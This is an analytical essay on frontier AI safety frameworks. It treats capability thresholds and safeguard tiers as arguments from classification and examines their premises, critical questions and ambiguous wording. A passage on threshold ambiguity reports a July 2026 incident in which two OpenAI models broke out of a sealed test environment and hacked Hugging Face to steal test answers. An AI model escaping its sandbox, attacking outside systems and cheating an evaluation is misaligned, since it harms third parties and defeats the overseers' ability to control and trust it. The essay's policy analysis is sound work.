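# Capability thresholds as arguments from classification in frontier AI safety frameworks

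## How frontier safety frameworks sort models into tiers

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models states which dangerous abilities it will look for, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add if it finds them. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, crippling cyberattacks, and AI research that runs faster than people can supervise it. Anthropic adopted the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. The companies wrote the frameworks as voluntary commitments, but legislators have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists such laws in California, New York and the European Union.

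All three companies sort models by what the models can do. The developer first writes a capability threshold, which is a description of a dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to talk a beginner through making a known pathogen. It then ties the threshold to a safeguard tier, which is a set of protections. These include security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft (weights are the numbers that training produces, and the main thing anyone needs to run a copy). They also include deployment measures, which limit what users can get out of the model through filters on questions and answers, checks on who gets access, and monitoring that catches abusers afterwards. Finally, the developer makes a determination, which is its official decision on whether a particular model has reached the threshold.

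A model moves to the heavier tier of safeguards once it has reached the capability threshold. Until then it keeps the lighter tier, on the reasoning that lighter safeguards are enough for a model of that class. Logicians who study everyday argument call this pattern an argument from verbal classification, in which someone puts a thing in a class and then ascribes to it the properties associated with that class. How far to trust the inference depends on the definitions, the tests and the safeguards, all of which differ among the three companies.

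### Four kinds of threshold

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train it, as in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 arithmetic operations. A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe harm from the model would be, given its safeguards and circumstances. An outcome threshold depends on whether the model would make a specified harmful event possible, such as an attack that kills thousands.

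In practice, developers use more than one kind of threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from an outcome, "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then sets thresholds at the capabilities that would meaningfully raise the risk of that harm. Developers can also use compute to decide when to test a model. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic scheduled a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months of accumulated improvements following the main training run.

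### The levels now in force

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. A newsletter article (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) still linked to it as the company's policy on 12 November.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the framework, but no replacement appears to have come out by mid-November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, still applies the framework's top cyber level, so the table below uses version 2.

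Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is now at version 3.1, dated April 2026. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has intermediate levels below them.

| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What the developer attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | ASL-3 protections or better |
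| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Published reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
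| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Replace the company's research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack-testing, external review |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Help a novice create a known threat | High-standard security; High-standard misuse safeguards before external release |
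| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Remove the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small | High-standard security; misuse safeguards for external release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
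| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or run novel attacks from a high-level goal | The same halt |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | The same halt |
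| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels for misuse (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation) | Give attackers enough help to add severe harm | A recommended security level; deployment safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research | Greatly speed up or automate AI research | A recommended security level; deployment safeguards |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It heads its list "Capability or usage threshold" because the threshold in the third row depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access they give it.

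For Anthropic, the last column covers only what the company plans to do by itself. Anthropic also publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For novel weapons, for instance, it plans to extend ASL-3-strength protection to more uses. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, a high level on a security scale devised by the research organisation RAND, so that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to succeed.

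OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model poses a meaningful risk of opening a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model and suitable security during development. For a Critical model, it requires the full safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Earlier versions of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its operations.

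### Three thresholds in their own words

The first biological threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. OpenAI's High level also concerns novices, and requires that a model give them "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline matters because both companies are interested in uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than without it.

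For novel weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, Anthropic imagines a different user, a team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, that team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in all. "Without the model" here means in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

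A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cyber if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world ..." without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in cyber, the first model to receive the label.

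Anthropic counts its AI-research threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" what it calls "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

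Doubling here means fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 9 times the "effective" scale. A year at the doubled rate therefore brings a scale-up of about 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than the 18 times that simply doubling 9 would give. Anthropic also distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input may not yield twice the rate of progress. Zinner reports that the company said in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

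OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a similar structure, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is to be a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, a lagging indicator, is to bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

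### Anthropic's old and new labels

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, the term covered both models and safeguards, so people could speak of an "ASL-3 model" as well as ASL-3 protections. Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards in October 2024, and version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes ASL Standards as technical and operational measures.

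ASL-2 is the lighter tier, for models that have not reached a dangerous threshold. ASL-3 is the heavier tier, with one standard for security and another for deployment, and under the older policy a threshold could call for either. On its page of policy updates Anthropic (2026) keeps the plan for the deployment half that it published in October 2024, which had four layers:

- access controls suited to the expected users
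- classifiers (AI models trained to recognise harmful content) that screen prompts and answers as they appear
- slower monitoring that looks for threats in more depth
- rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions

The 2026 policy still requires classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and several security measures. Since May 2025, the security standard has explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its scope.

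Anthropic now uses the ASL labels only for protections it already has in place. For future capability levels, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 covers non-novel weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic uses this shorthand in its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) but not in the policy itself. The digits don't correspond to ASL numbers; for example, a model that reaches CB-1 needs ASL-3 protections. Documents from before 2026 also mention two earlier thresholds: CBRN-3, which included radiological and nuclear weapons as well, and AI R&D-4, which covered automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

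### How a developer reaches a determination

Sorting models into tiers begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities whose risks pass five tests. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm; evaluations must be able to measure the capability; the harm must be severe; it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021; and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently sets no thresholds for nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

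OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. These measure proxies, since nobody can test directly whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages from first idea to release and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the capability level. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Even so, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. If the automated results need support, it can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour,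 or assessments by outside organisations. Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel drawn from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, but it is not bound by the scores and weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers.

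Anthropic relies less on tests fixed in advance, and writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its internal experts assess the evidence and draft a Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

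OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards asking for a written argument alongside the test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides that claim into smaller ones and ties each to the tests, observations or reasoning that support it. OpenAI lists safety cases among its newly introduced processes, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its assessment of misalignment as eight numbered claims.

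## The argument from a model's level to its safeguards

When a developer announces that a new model has not reached a threshold and will keep its present safeguards, the announcement depends on several claims, and one of them can be false even if the rest are true. Logicians who study everyday argument separate such claims using argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning written out as premises and a conclusion. Most schemes are defeasible, meaning that an argument of that kind is reasonable to accept for now, but new evidence or an exception could defeat it. Many schemes therefore come with critical questions about where such arguments tend to fail.

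### Classifying by a definition

Walton (2008), in *Arguing from Definition to Verbal Classification*, sets out the scheme for argument from verbal classification in a form that he first published in 1996. Here *a* is some individual thing, and F and G are properties:

- *a* has property F.
- Whatever has property F counts as having property G.
- So *a* has property G.

Walton's everyday example comes from Arthur Hastings, whose 1963 doctoral thesis gave the first systematic account of these arguments. In this example, voluntary health insurance was a poor buy because insurers spent about 60% of the premiums on overheads and profits, leaving about 40 cents of each dollar for benefits. F is paying out about 40 cents on the dollar, and G is being a poor buy.

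Hastings laid this argument out in a format devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The evidence is the 40% return. The warrant, a general statement that connects the evidence to the conclusion, is that a 40% return on health insurance is a poor one. The format also allows an exception, and Hastings's was "unless other companies can do better". (Presumably the sweeping verdict on voluntary insurance would fail if some insurers paid out a good deal more.) This exception makes the argument defeasible, meaning that someone could accept the 40% figure, agree that such a return is generally poor, and still have grounds for withdrawing the conclusion later.

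The 1996 scheme has a weakness, which Walton and Macagno (2008), in *Reasoning from Classifications and Definitions*, bring out with an absurd case. "This is red, whatever is red is blue, so this is blue" fits the pattern perfectly, because nothing in the pattern explains why having F should make a thing G. Their own version ties the two together with a definition, D:

- *a* fits definition D.
- D is the definition of G, and whatever fits the definition of G counts as G.
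- So *a* has property G.

The strength of the argument depends largely on D. Suppose someone argues that a company is a monopoly because it has exclusive control of the soft drinks market. That argument relies on the usual definition of "monopoly". Arguing that a company is a monopoly because it is the biggest in that market requires defining "monopoly" as the biggest firm in its field, which hardly anyone would accept. The two arguments have the same logical form, and the first is better only because of its definition.

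Hastings also described the reverse move, from a thing's class to its further characteristics. Once someone has classified the insurance as a poor buy, they can conclude that nobody should buy it. A developer makes both moves, first from a model's abilities to its class and then from that class to the safeguards the model needs.

### The argument in seven steps

Take the old CBRN-3 weapons threshold from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Suppose that the company has tested a model, M, and wants to keep it on the lighter tier. Written out in full, its argument runs like this:

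1. Evidence premise: M cannot significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
2. Definition premise: the ability described in step 1 is the correct definition of the level.
3. So M is below the level.
4. Closure premise: a model below the level needs only the lighter tier.
5. So the framework requires only the lighter tier for M.
6. Adequacy premise: the lighter tier keeps the risk of every model below the level acceptable.
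7. So the lighter tier is safe enough for M.

Version 2.2 had several thresholds, and the company can conclude that its framework requires no further safeguards only if the first five steps succeed for each one. A model could fall short of the weapons threshold and still need stronger security because it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher.

The argument also applies to more capable models. Under version 2.2, a model that had passed one threshold and had ASL-3 protections still had to be far enough below the next threshold. Anthropic planned a follow-up assessment to confirm that such a model did not need ASL-4. ASL-3 is the lighter tier in that comparison, and the company has to make the same seven-step argument again with harder criteria.

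### Compliance and safety

Step 7, which is about what might happen in the world, follows from steps 3 and 6. It doesn't depend on step 5, which is about what a document requires, so it would follow even if nobody had written a framework.

A developer can make the closure premise true by writing it into its policy, but whether the adequacy premise is true depends on attackers, the model and how well the filters and locks work.

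The definition premise also has to meet a different standard. For compliance, the correct definition of a level is the one the framework gives, much as a contract can define its own terms. Walton, following Edward Schiappa, favours judging definitions in general by the purpose for which someone proposed them. If the purpose is to decide which models can safely have less protection, the definition has to pick out models that really are less dangerous. A definition can fail to do this even if it works well for checking whether a company kept its promise.

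A company can comply with its safety policy and still have safeguards that are too weak. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that might require stronger safeguards than ASL-2 and promised to keep assessing it, but set no threshold or required safeguards for it. If a model had alarming cyber skills but was below every threshold, Anthropic could have kept it on ASL-2 in full compliance with those thresholds, even though the policy allowed that ASL-2 might be too weak. A company can also break its policy without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a scheduled test on a model too limited to be dangerous.

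People can easily infer safety from compliance because the label "below the threshold" already sounds like a verdict. Walton imagines a theological dispute in which one side argues, "Your thesis is heresy. Therefore, your thesis is wrong." If heresy is any view that contradicts church dogma, the accused can admit to heresy and deny being wrong. Similarly, a model can be below the threshold without being safe, even though the label sounds reassuring.

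### The gap below the threshold

A threshold rule runs in one direction. Version 2.2 called for an upgrade if a model reached the level, and from a rule like that it is tempting to argue:

- If a model is at the level, it needs the stronger tier.
- This model is not at the level.
- So it does not need the stronger tier.

The conclusion does not follow. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent (the antecedent is the "if" part of a conditional statement). Suppose a park bans vehicles. A horse isn't a vehicle, but another bylaw may keep out large animals. Similarly, a model below the level might need stronger safeguards for a reason the threshold doesn't cover, or because the lighter safeguards were too weak from the start.

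Some arguments from what a thing is *not* are good. Walton discusses one from the United States Supreme Court, which he calls a negative argument from classification. The court held that Congress may regulate activities under its power over interstate commerce only if they are economic. Violent crimes motivated by gender are not economic activities, so Congress may not regulate them under that power. The conclusion follows because the word "only" makes being economic a necessary condition. If the court had held merely that Congress *may* regulate economic activities, nothing would have followed about other activities.

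The below-threshold argument contains two negative steps, and each depends on its own "only" premise. One step goes from "M fails the criteria" to "M is below the level", and it is valid if only models that meet the criteria can be at the level. A full definition guarantees this, since anything that lacks the defining features falls outside the class. If the definition offers alternatives, the developer has to rule out all of them. For example, Anthropic's current AI-research threshold is met in either of two cases, so a model that cannot replace the company's researchers may still meet it.

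A developer can also exclude a model without using the whole definition. Walton and Macagno point out that a building is a house because people live in it, so four walls, a roof and a foundation are not enough to make one. But a missing roof would still be a fair reason to deny that something is a house. Anthropic used a similar shortcut in version 2.2, where it could rule out both of its AI-research thresholds by finding that a model could not autonomously carry out a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks. If a model could do them, Anthropic would have begun testing for the full capability rather than automatically treating the thresholds as reached.

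The shortcut is sound if no model can reach either threshold without being able to do those tasks. That assumption seems safe for the lower threshold, which covered the work of an entry-level researcher. It is less obviously safe for the upper one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, because a model might conceivably cause that through its research ideas while remaining a mediocre engineer.

The other negative step, from "M is below the level" to "the framework requires only the lighter tier", needs the closure premise to justify the word "only". Anthropic wrote such a premise into version 2.2. If a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing thresholds, the ASL-2 Standard was "appropriate" and Anthropic could deploy or store the model. This separate permission repaired the logic, because the company no longer had to infer permission from the rule about models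 that do reach a threshold.

However, the permission covered only models far enough below the threshold, partly because a user, or someone who stole the model, might fine-tune it into something more capable in the months after testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below, it would "act as though" the model had surpassed the threshold. A footnote made this rule slightly less clear. If a model was "just barely below the threshold", the Responsible Scaling Officer could shorten the next stretch of training until ASL-3 measures were in place, which suggests that such a model could stay on the lighter tier in the meantime.

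If "appropriate" means that the rules permit the lighter tier, the sentence states the closure premise and makes it true. If it means that the lighter tier is good enough for the risk, the sentence asserts the adequacy premise and needs evidence. Version 2.2 required some evidence before the company could keep a model on ASL-2. The company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, and that no unexamined route carried substantial risk. The ASL-3 security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The policy justified this limit by stating that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This is the right kind of support for an adequacy premise because it ties a missing protection to something that models in the class cannot do.

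A developer could not avoid this work by defining a threshold as the point at which existing safeguards stop being enough. Every model below the threshold would then be safe on the lighter tier by definition, but the developer would have to show that ASL-2 stops being enough at exactly the point where a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree. Version 2.2 did not define thresholds this way. It associated them with a "meaningful increase" in risk, and a risk can increase at the threshold even if it was already too high before.

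### Rules and exceptions

The closure premise is really a rule, and there is a separate scheme for rules. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, call it argument from an established rule. Slightly simplified, it runs:

- If doing A is the established rule for someone, they must do A, unless the case is an exception.
- Doing A is the established rule for this person.
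- So this person must do A.

The scheme's conclusion contains "must", which a classification alone cannot support. For example, the fact that a bicycle is a vehicle does not oblige anyone to get off it unless a rule about vehicles requires it. Similarly, "M is below the level" implies something about what the developer must do only when combined with a rule for models below the level.

Walton and Macagno compare their scheme with a legal one from Verheij, which lets one draw a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions hold in the present case. Neither scheme supports a conclusion when the conditions fail. A judge who finds that a statute does not apply has to look for another rule, and so does a developer whose model is below a threshold.

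The wording of the established-rule scheme suggests critical questions about whether the rule exists, whether it applies to this party and this action, and whether the case is an exception. Walton and Macagno illustrate exceptions with an ambulance that has to enter a park where vehicles are banned. Letting it in may lead the authorities to rewrite the rule as "no vehicles except ambulances". A model that needed ASL-3 protections while below every threshold would be a similar exception to the closure premise. In Version 2.2, Anthropic left room for a rewrite by saying that it might identify additional thresholds as its understanding developed.

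### Which question tests which premise

Hastings attached seven critical questions to the step that places something in a class and three to the step from the class to its characteristics. Walton's 1996 scheme has two, and Walton and Macagno's has three. The table lists shortened versions of all these questions, along with the questions about rules, and matches each to a premise of the below-threshold argument.

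| Critical question | Where it comes from | Premise it tests | The same question about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the implicit definition? | Hastings, into a class | Definition | Which criteria mark the level? |
| Are the criteria acceptable as a definition? | Hastings, into a class | Definition | Would a model that fails them really lack the dangerous ability? |
| Are there exceptions or qualifications? | Hastings, into a class | Definition | Does the level leave out some users, tools or weapons? |
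| Are other criteria necessary? | Hastings, into a class | Definition | Is there another way to be this dangerous that the criteria omit? |
| Do the characteristics meet the criteria? | Hastings, into a class | Evidence | Do the results show that the model fails the criteria? |
| Are there enough characteristics to justify inclusion? | Hastings, into a class | Evidence | Did the tests cover enough to justify exclusion? |
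| Would another category fit better? | Hastings, into a class | Closure | Is the model in some other class that needs stronger safeguards? |
| Does *a* definitely have F? | Walton | Evidence | Is there room for doubt that the model falls short? |
| Does the classification hold strongly? | Walton | Definition, closure or adequacy | How firm is each general statement in the argument? |
| Is D adequate, given the alternatives? | Walton and Macagno | Definition | Would a rival definition put the model at the level? |
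| Is the definition merely stipulative or biased? | Walton and Macagno | Definition | Did the developer's own interests shape the level? |
| Does *a* actually fit D? | Walton and Macagno | Evidence | Is the model actually below the level as defined? |
| Is the definition accurate or agreed? | Hastings, out of a class | Definition | Do people outside the company accept the level as described? |
| Do the characteristics follow? | Hastings, out of a class | Closure or adequacy | Does being below the level imply a lighter duty, or an acceptable risk? |
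| Do any principles conflict with this or supersede it? | Hastings, out of a class | Closure | Does a law or another part of the framework ask for more? |
| Does the rule exist, and does it apply here? | Wording of the established-rule scheme | Closure | Does the framework really permit the lighter tier for this model? |
| Is the case an exception? | Wording of the established-rule scheme | Closure | Does something unusual about this model call for more protection? |

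Vague wording weakens the evidence premise as well as the definition premise, because a developer can hardly show that a model does not meet a criterion whose meaning is unsettled.

Hastings wrote his questions for people who want to put something into a class, so two of them must be reversed for a developer who wants to keep a model out. In the insurance case, the danger is that someone calls a policy a poor buy on too few criteria. A threshold's definition can instead require too much, so that a hazardous model falls outside it by failing to meet a single criterion. For example, one branch of OpenAI's Critical level in cyber requires a model to work "without human intervention", so a model that found and exploited the same flaws with a little human help would not meet that branch.

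The question about sufficient characteristics changes in a similar way. Placing a thing in a class requires showing that it has every required feature, while excluding it requires showing only that it lacks one. A test in which that feature did not appear may not be enough to show that the thing lacks it.

Only two of the questions apply to the adequacy premise, Walton's about the strength of the classification and Hastings's about whether the characteristics follow. Both are too general to lead anyone to ask how a particular filter performs against a determined attacker. A reviewer could get satisfactory answers to all seven of the best-known questions, which concern the move into a class, without learning anything about whether the lighter tier works.

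### Lumer's objection

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton’s Argument Schemes*, doubts that schemes of this sort can show whether an argument is good. He holds that a good argument sets out sufficient conditions for accepting its conclusion, so that the reader can check them. He judged that 79 of the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in the standard collection by Walton, Chris Reed and Macagno do not guarantee an acceptable conclusion. Many leave out what he calls the real main premise, the general statement that connects the particular facts to the conclusion. In one scheme, for instance, a claim is taken to be true because a source in a position to know about the subject asserts it. The missing premise is that such sources are right in the vast majority of cases.

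The formal part of this complaint does not apply to the scheme from definition to classification. Lumer himself notes that this scheme, like two of the schemes for rules, has the form of modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q), which guarantees a true conclusion when the premises are true.

Lumer's complaint does apply to the below-threshold argument as people would naturally state it: "The model is below the threshold, so the lighter safeguards are enough." That sentence omits both the closure premise and the adequacy premise, the second of which connects the model's level to safety. Lumer objects to shortened arguments on the practical grounds that readers have to reconstruct the missing premise before they can check it, and nothing prompts them to try.

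He adds that when a conclusion holds only "most likely", the main premise usually explains why, and an argument without that premise gives the reader no basis for the qualification. Developers can drop such qualifications when they draw their conclusions. Under version 2.2, the company had to assess whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving it after training. An argument from that assessment can establish only that the lighter tier is *probably* enough for M, if no such advance arrives.

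Walton, Reed and Macagno give a reply that Lumer quotes and rejects. They leave premises out on purpose because the speaker may deny having meant an added one, which makes adding it "perilous". On their view, a defeasible argument needs to succeed in a dialogue. Someone who puts forward an argument that fits a scheme shifts the burden of proof to the listener, who must either accept the conclusion or ask a critical question. Critical questions bring in whatever the argument left out. Asking one shifts the burden back, and if the speaker has no adequate answer, the argument lapses until they find one. So a developer that reports a model as below the level has given a real reason for lighter safeguards. The reason stands until someone asks, say, whether those safeguards would stop a competent thief, and gets no good answer.

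Lumer accepts that critical questions help find weak points in an argument, but he denies that asking and answering them can make the argument good. Whether its premises are true and support its conclusion does not depend on anyone's asking. Readers can evaluate an argument in a book even when its author is dead and can't defend it. Lumer reports Ian Dove's reply that the reader can imagine the missing partner and work out what a follower of Plato would say on Plato's behalf. Lumer also went through the critical questions in the collection and found only one that asks for a missing premise, so anyone who relies on the stock questions may leave gaps in an argument unfilled.

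The reply works fairly well for the conclusion about compliance. A framework can assign the burden of proof, and version 2.2 put it on the company, which had to treat a model as past the threshold if it could not show otherwise. Lumer's argument is stronger for the conclusion about safety. If the lighter tier is too weak, it remains so even if no outsider asks about it. Outsiders may also not know enough to ask, because Anthropic planned to publish its evaluation materials with the sensitive information removed. If a developer states the adequacy premise and its evidence, readers don't have to guess what to ask.

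## Vague and ambiguous threshold definitions

A below-threshold argument needs a definition that determines which models reach the threshold. Without one, no test result can show that a model falls short. A definition can be unclear because it is vague, ambiguous, underspecified or open-textured, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

A definition is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people who have basic technical training. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten would surely count, but one that only saved the novice an afternoon of library research would not. The definition doesn't specify where between these cases help becomes significant, and words with this kind of vagueness give rise to the sorites paradox.

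A definition is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. To meet one branch of OpenAI's Critical level in cyber, a model must produce zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". That could mean that the model must produce exploits at every level, including the most severe, or that exploits of any severity count. The difference mattered in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical. But Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Johnston also saw room for dispute, since the phrase might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control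 of an operating system.

When OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical in September, its summary of the level omitted the phrase about severity and replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. A summary in a blog post does not amend a framework, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still gave the original criteria in late October.

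A definition is underspecified if it leaves out something readers need in order to apply it. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI does not say whose operations it means. A small criminal gang may lack skilled programmers, while a state agency may lack only time. OpenAI also gives no date for "existing". Its biological threshold specifies both the user (a novice) and the baseline (the tools of 2021). Adding these details to the cyber threshold would clarify which attacker it refers to, but it would still be vague about how far a bottleneck has to shrink.

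Open texture is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for how any general rule becomes unclear in cases its drafters did not foresee. His example, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that drafters cannot imagine every case, and that they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. The drafters of the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but they never had to decide how much of it to give up for children who like toy cars. Someone has to decide that when a child brings one to the park.

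The July incident raised a similar problem for the other branch of OpenAI's Critical level, which covers a model that can carry out a novel attack "given only a high level desired goal". The drafters presumably pictured a person who wants an attack and asks for one, but the two models attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test they had been set. It is unclear whether a good test score counts as the "desired goal", and whether a definition of what a "model" can do covers two models together. Most of the experts Nolan interviewed thought that the incident pointed to Critical. They may be right, but their best reason would be the purpose of the level, because the wording alone does not settle whether it applies.

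### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and set the threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out, and Anthropic acknowledged, that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, which followed in April, adopted the capabilities interpretation.

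The same model can meet the threshold under one reading but not the other. Suppose an advance takes a laboratory twelve months, with six months of staff work and six months of waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. A new model, M, lets the staff work twice as fast but does not shorten the wait, so the advance now takes 3 + 6 = 9 months.

M has reached the threshold on the productivity reading, because each researcher gets twice as much done, but it is well short on the capability reading, because the laboratory makes twelve months' progress in nine, or 1.33 times the old rate. Speeding up the staff could never take this laboratory past the threshold on the capability reading. Even if the staff did their share instantly, twelve months' progress would still take six months, which is exactly double the old rate. Real laboratories overlap thinking and waiting, so the figures would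 differ, but any bottleneck that a model leaves in place has a similar effect.

The productivity reading can be stricter than the capability reading. AI systems that ran their own research projects could double the pace of progress while human researchers got no more done than before. Those systems would meet the capability reading but arguably fail the productivity reading.

In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also ruled out the simpler misreading described earlier, which takes double a ninefold yearly scale-up to be 18 times rather than 81. Sixteen months at the normal rate would give an increase of 9^(16/12), or about 19 times, so the misreading would put M just over the threshold, although M is far below the correct threshold of 81 times.

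Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, from the pace of progress in 2018–2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. If bigger budgets alone had raised the pace to 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, doubling the old baseline would take 2 times that average, and doubling the new one would take 3 times. A company that reached 2.5 times the average with AI help would pass the threshold in version 3.0 but fall short of the doubling required in version 3.1. But version 3.1 added a second way to reach the threshold, by replacing the research staff.

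Anthropic described the update as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance of the policy. The new wording may be what the company had meant all along. But the change was larger for outsiders, who had only the published sentence, because a model like M could have been above the threshold in March and below it in April.

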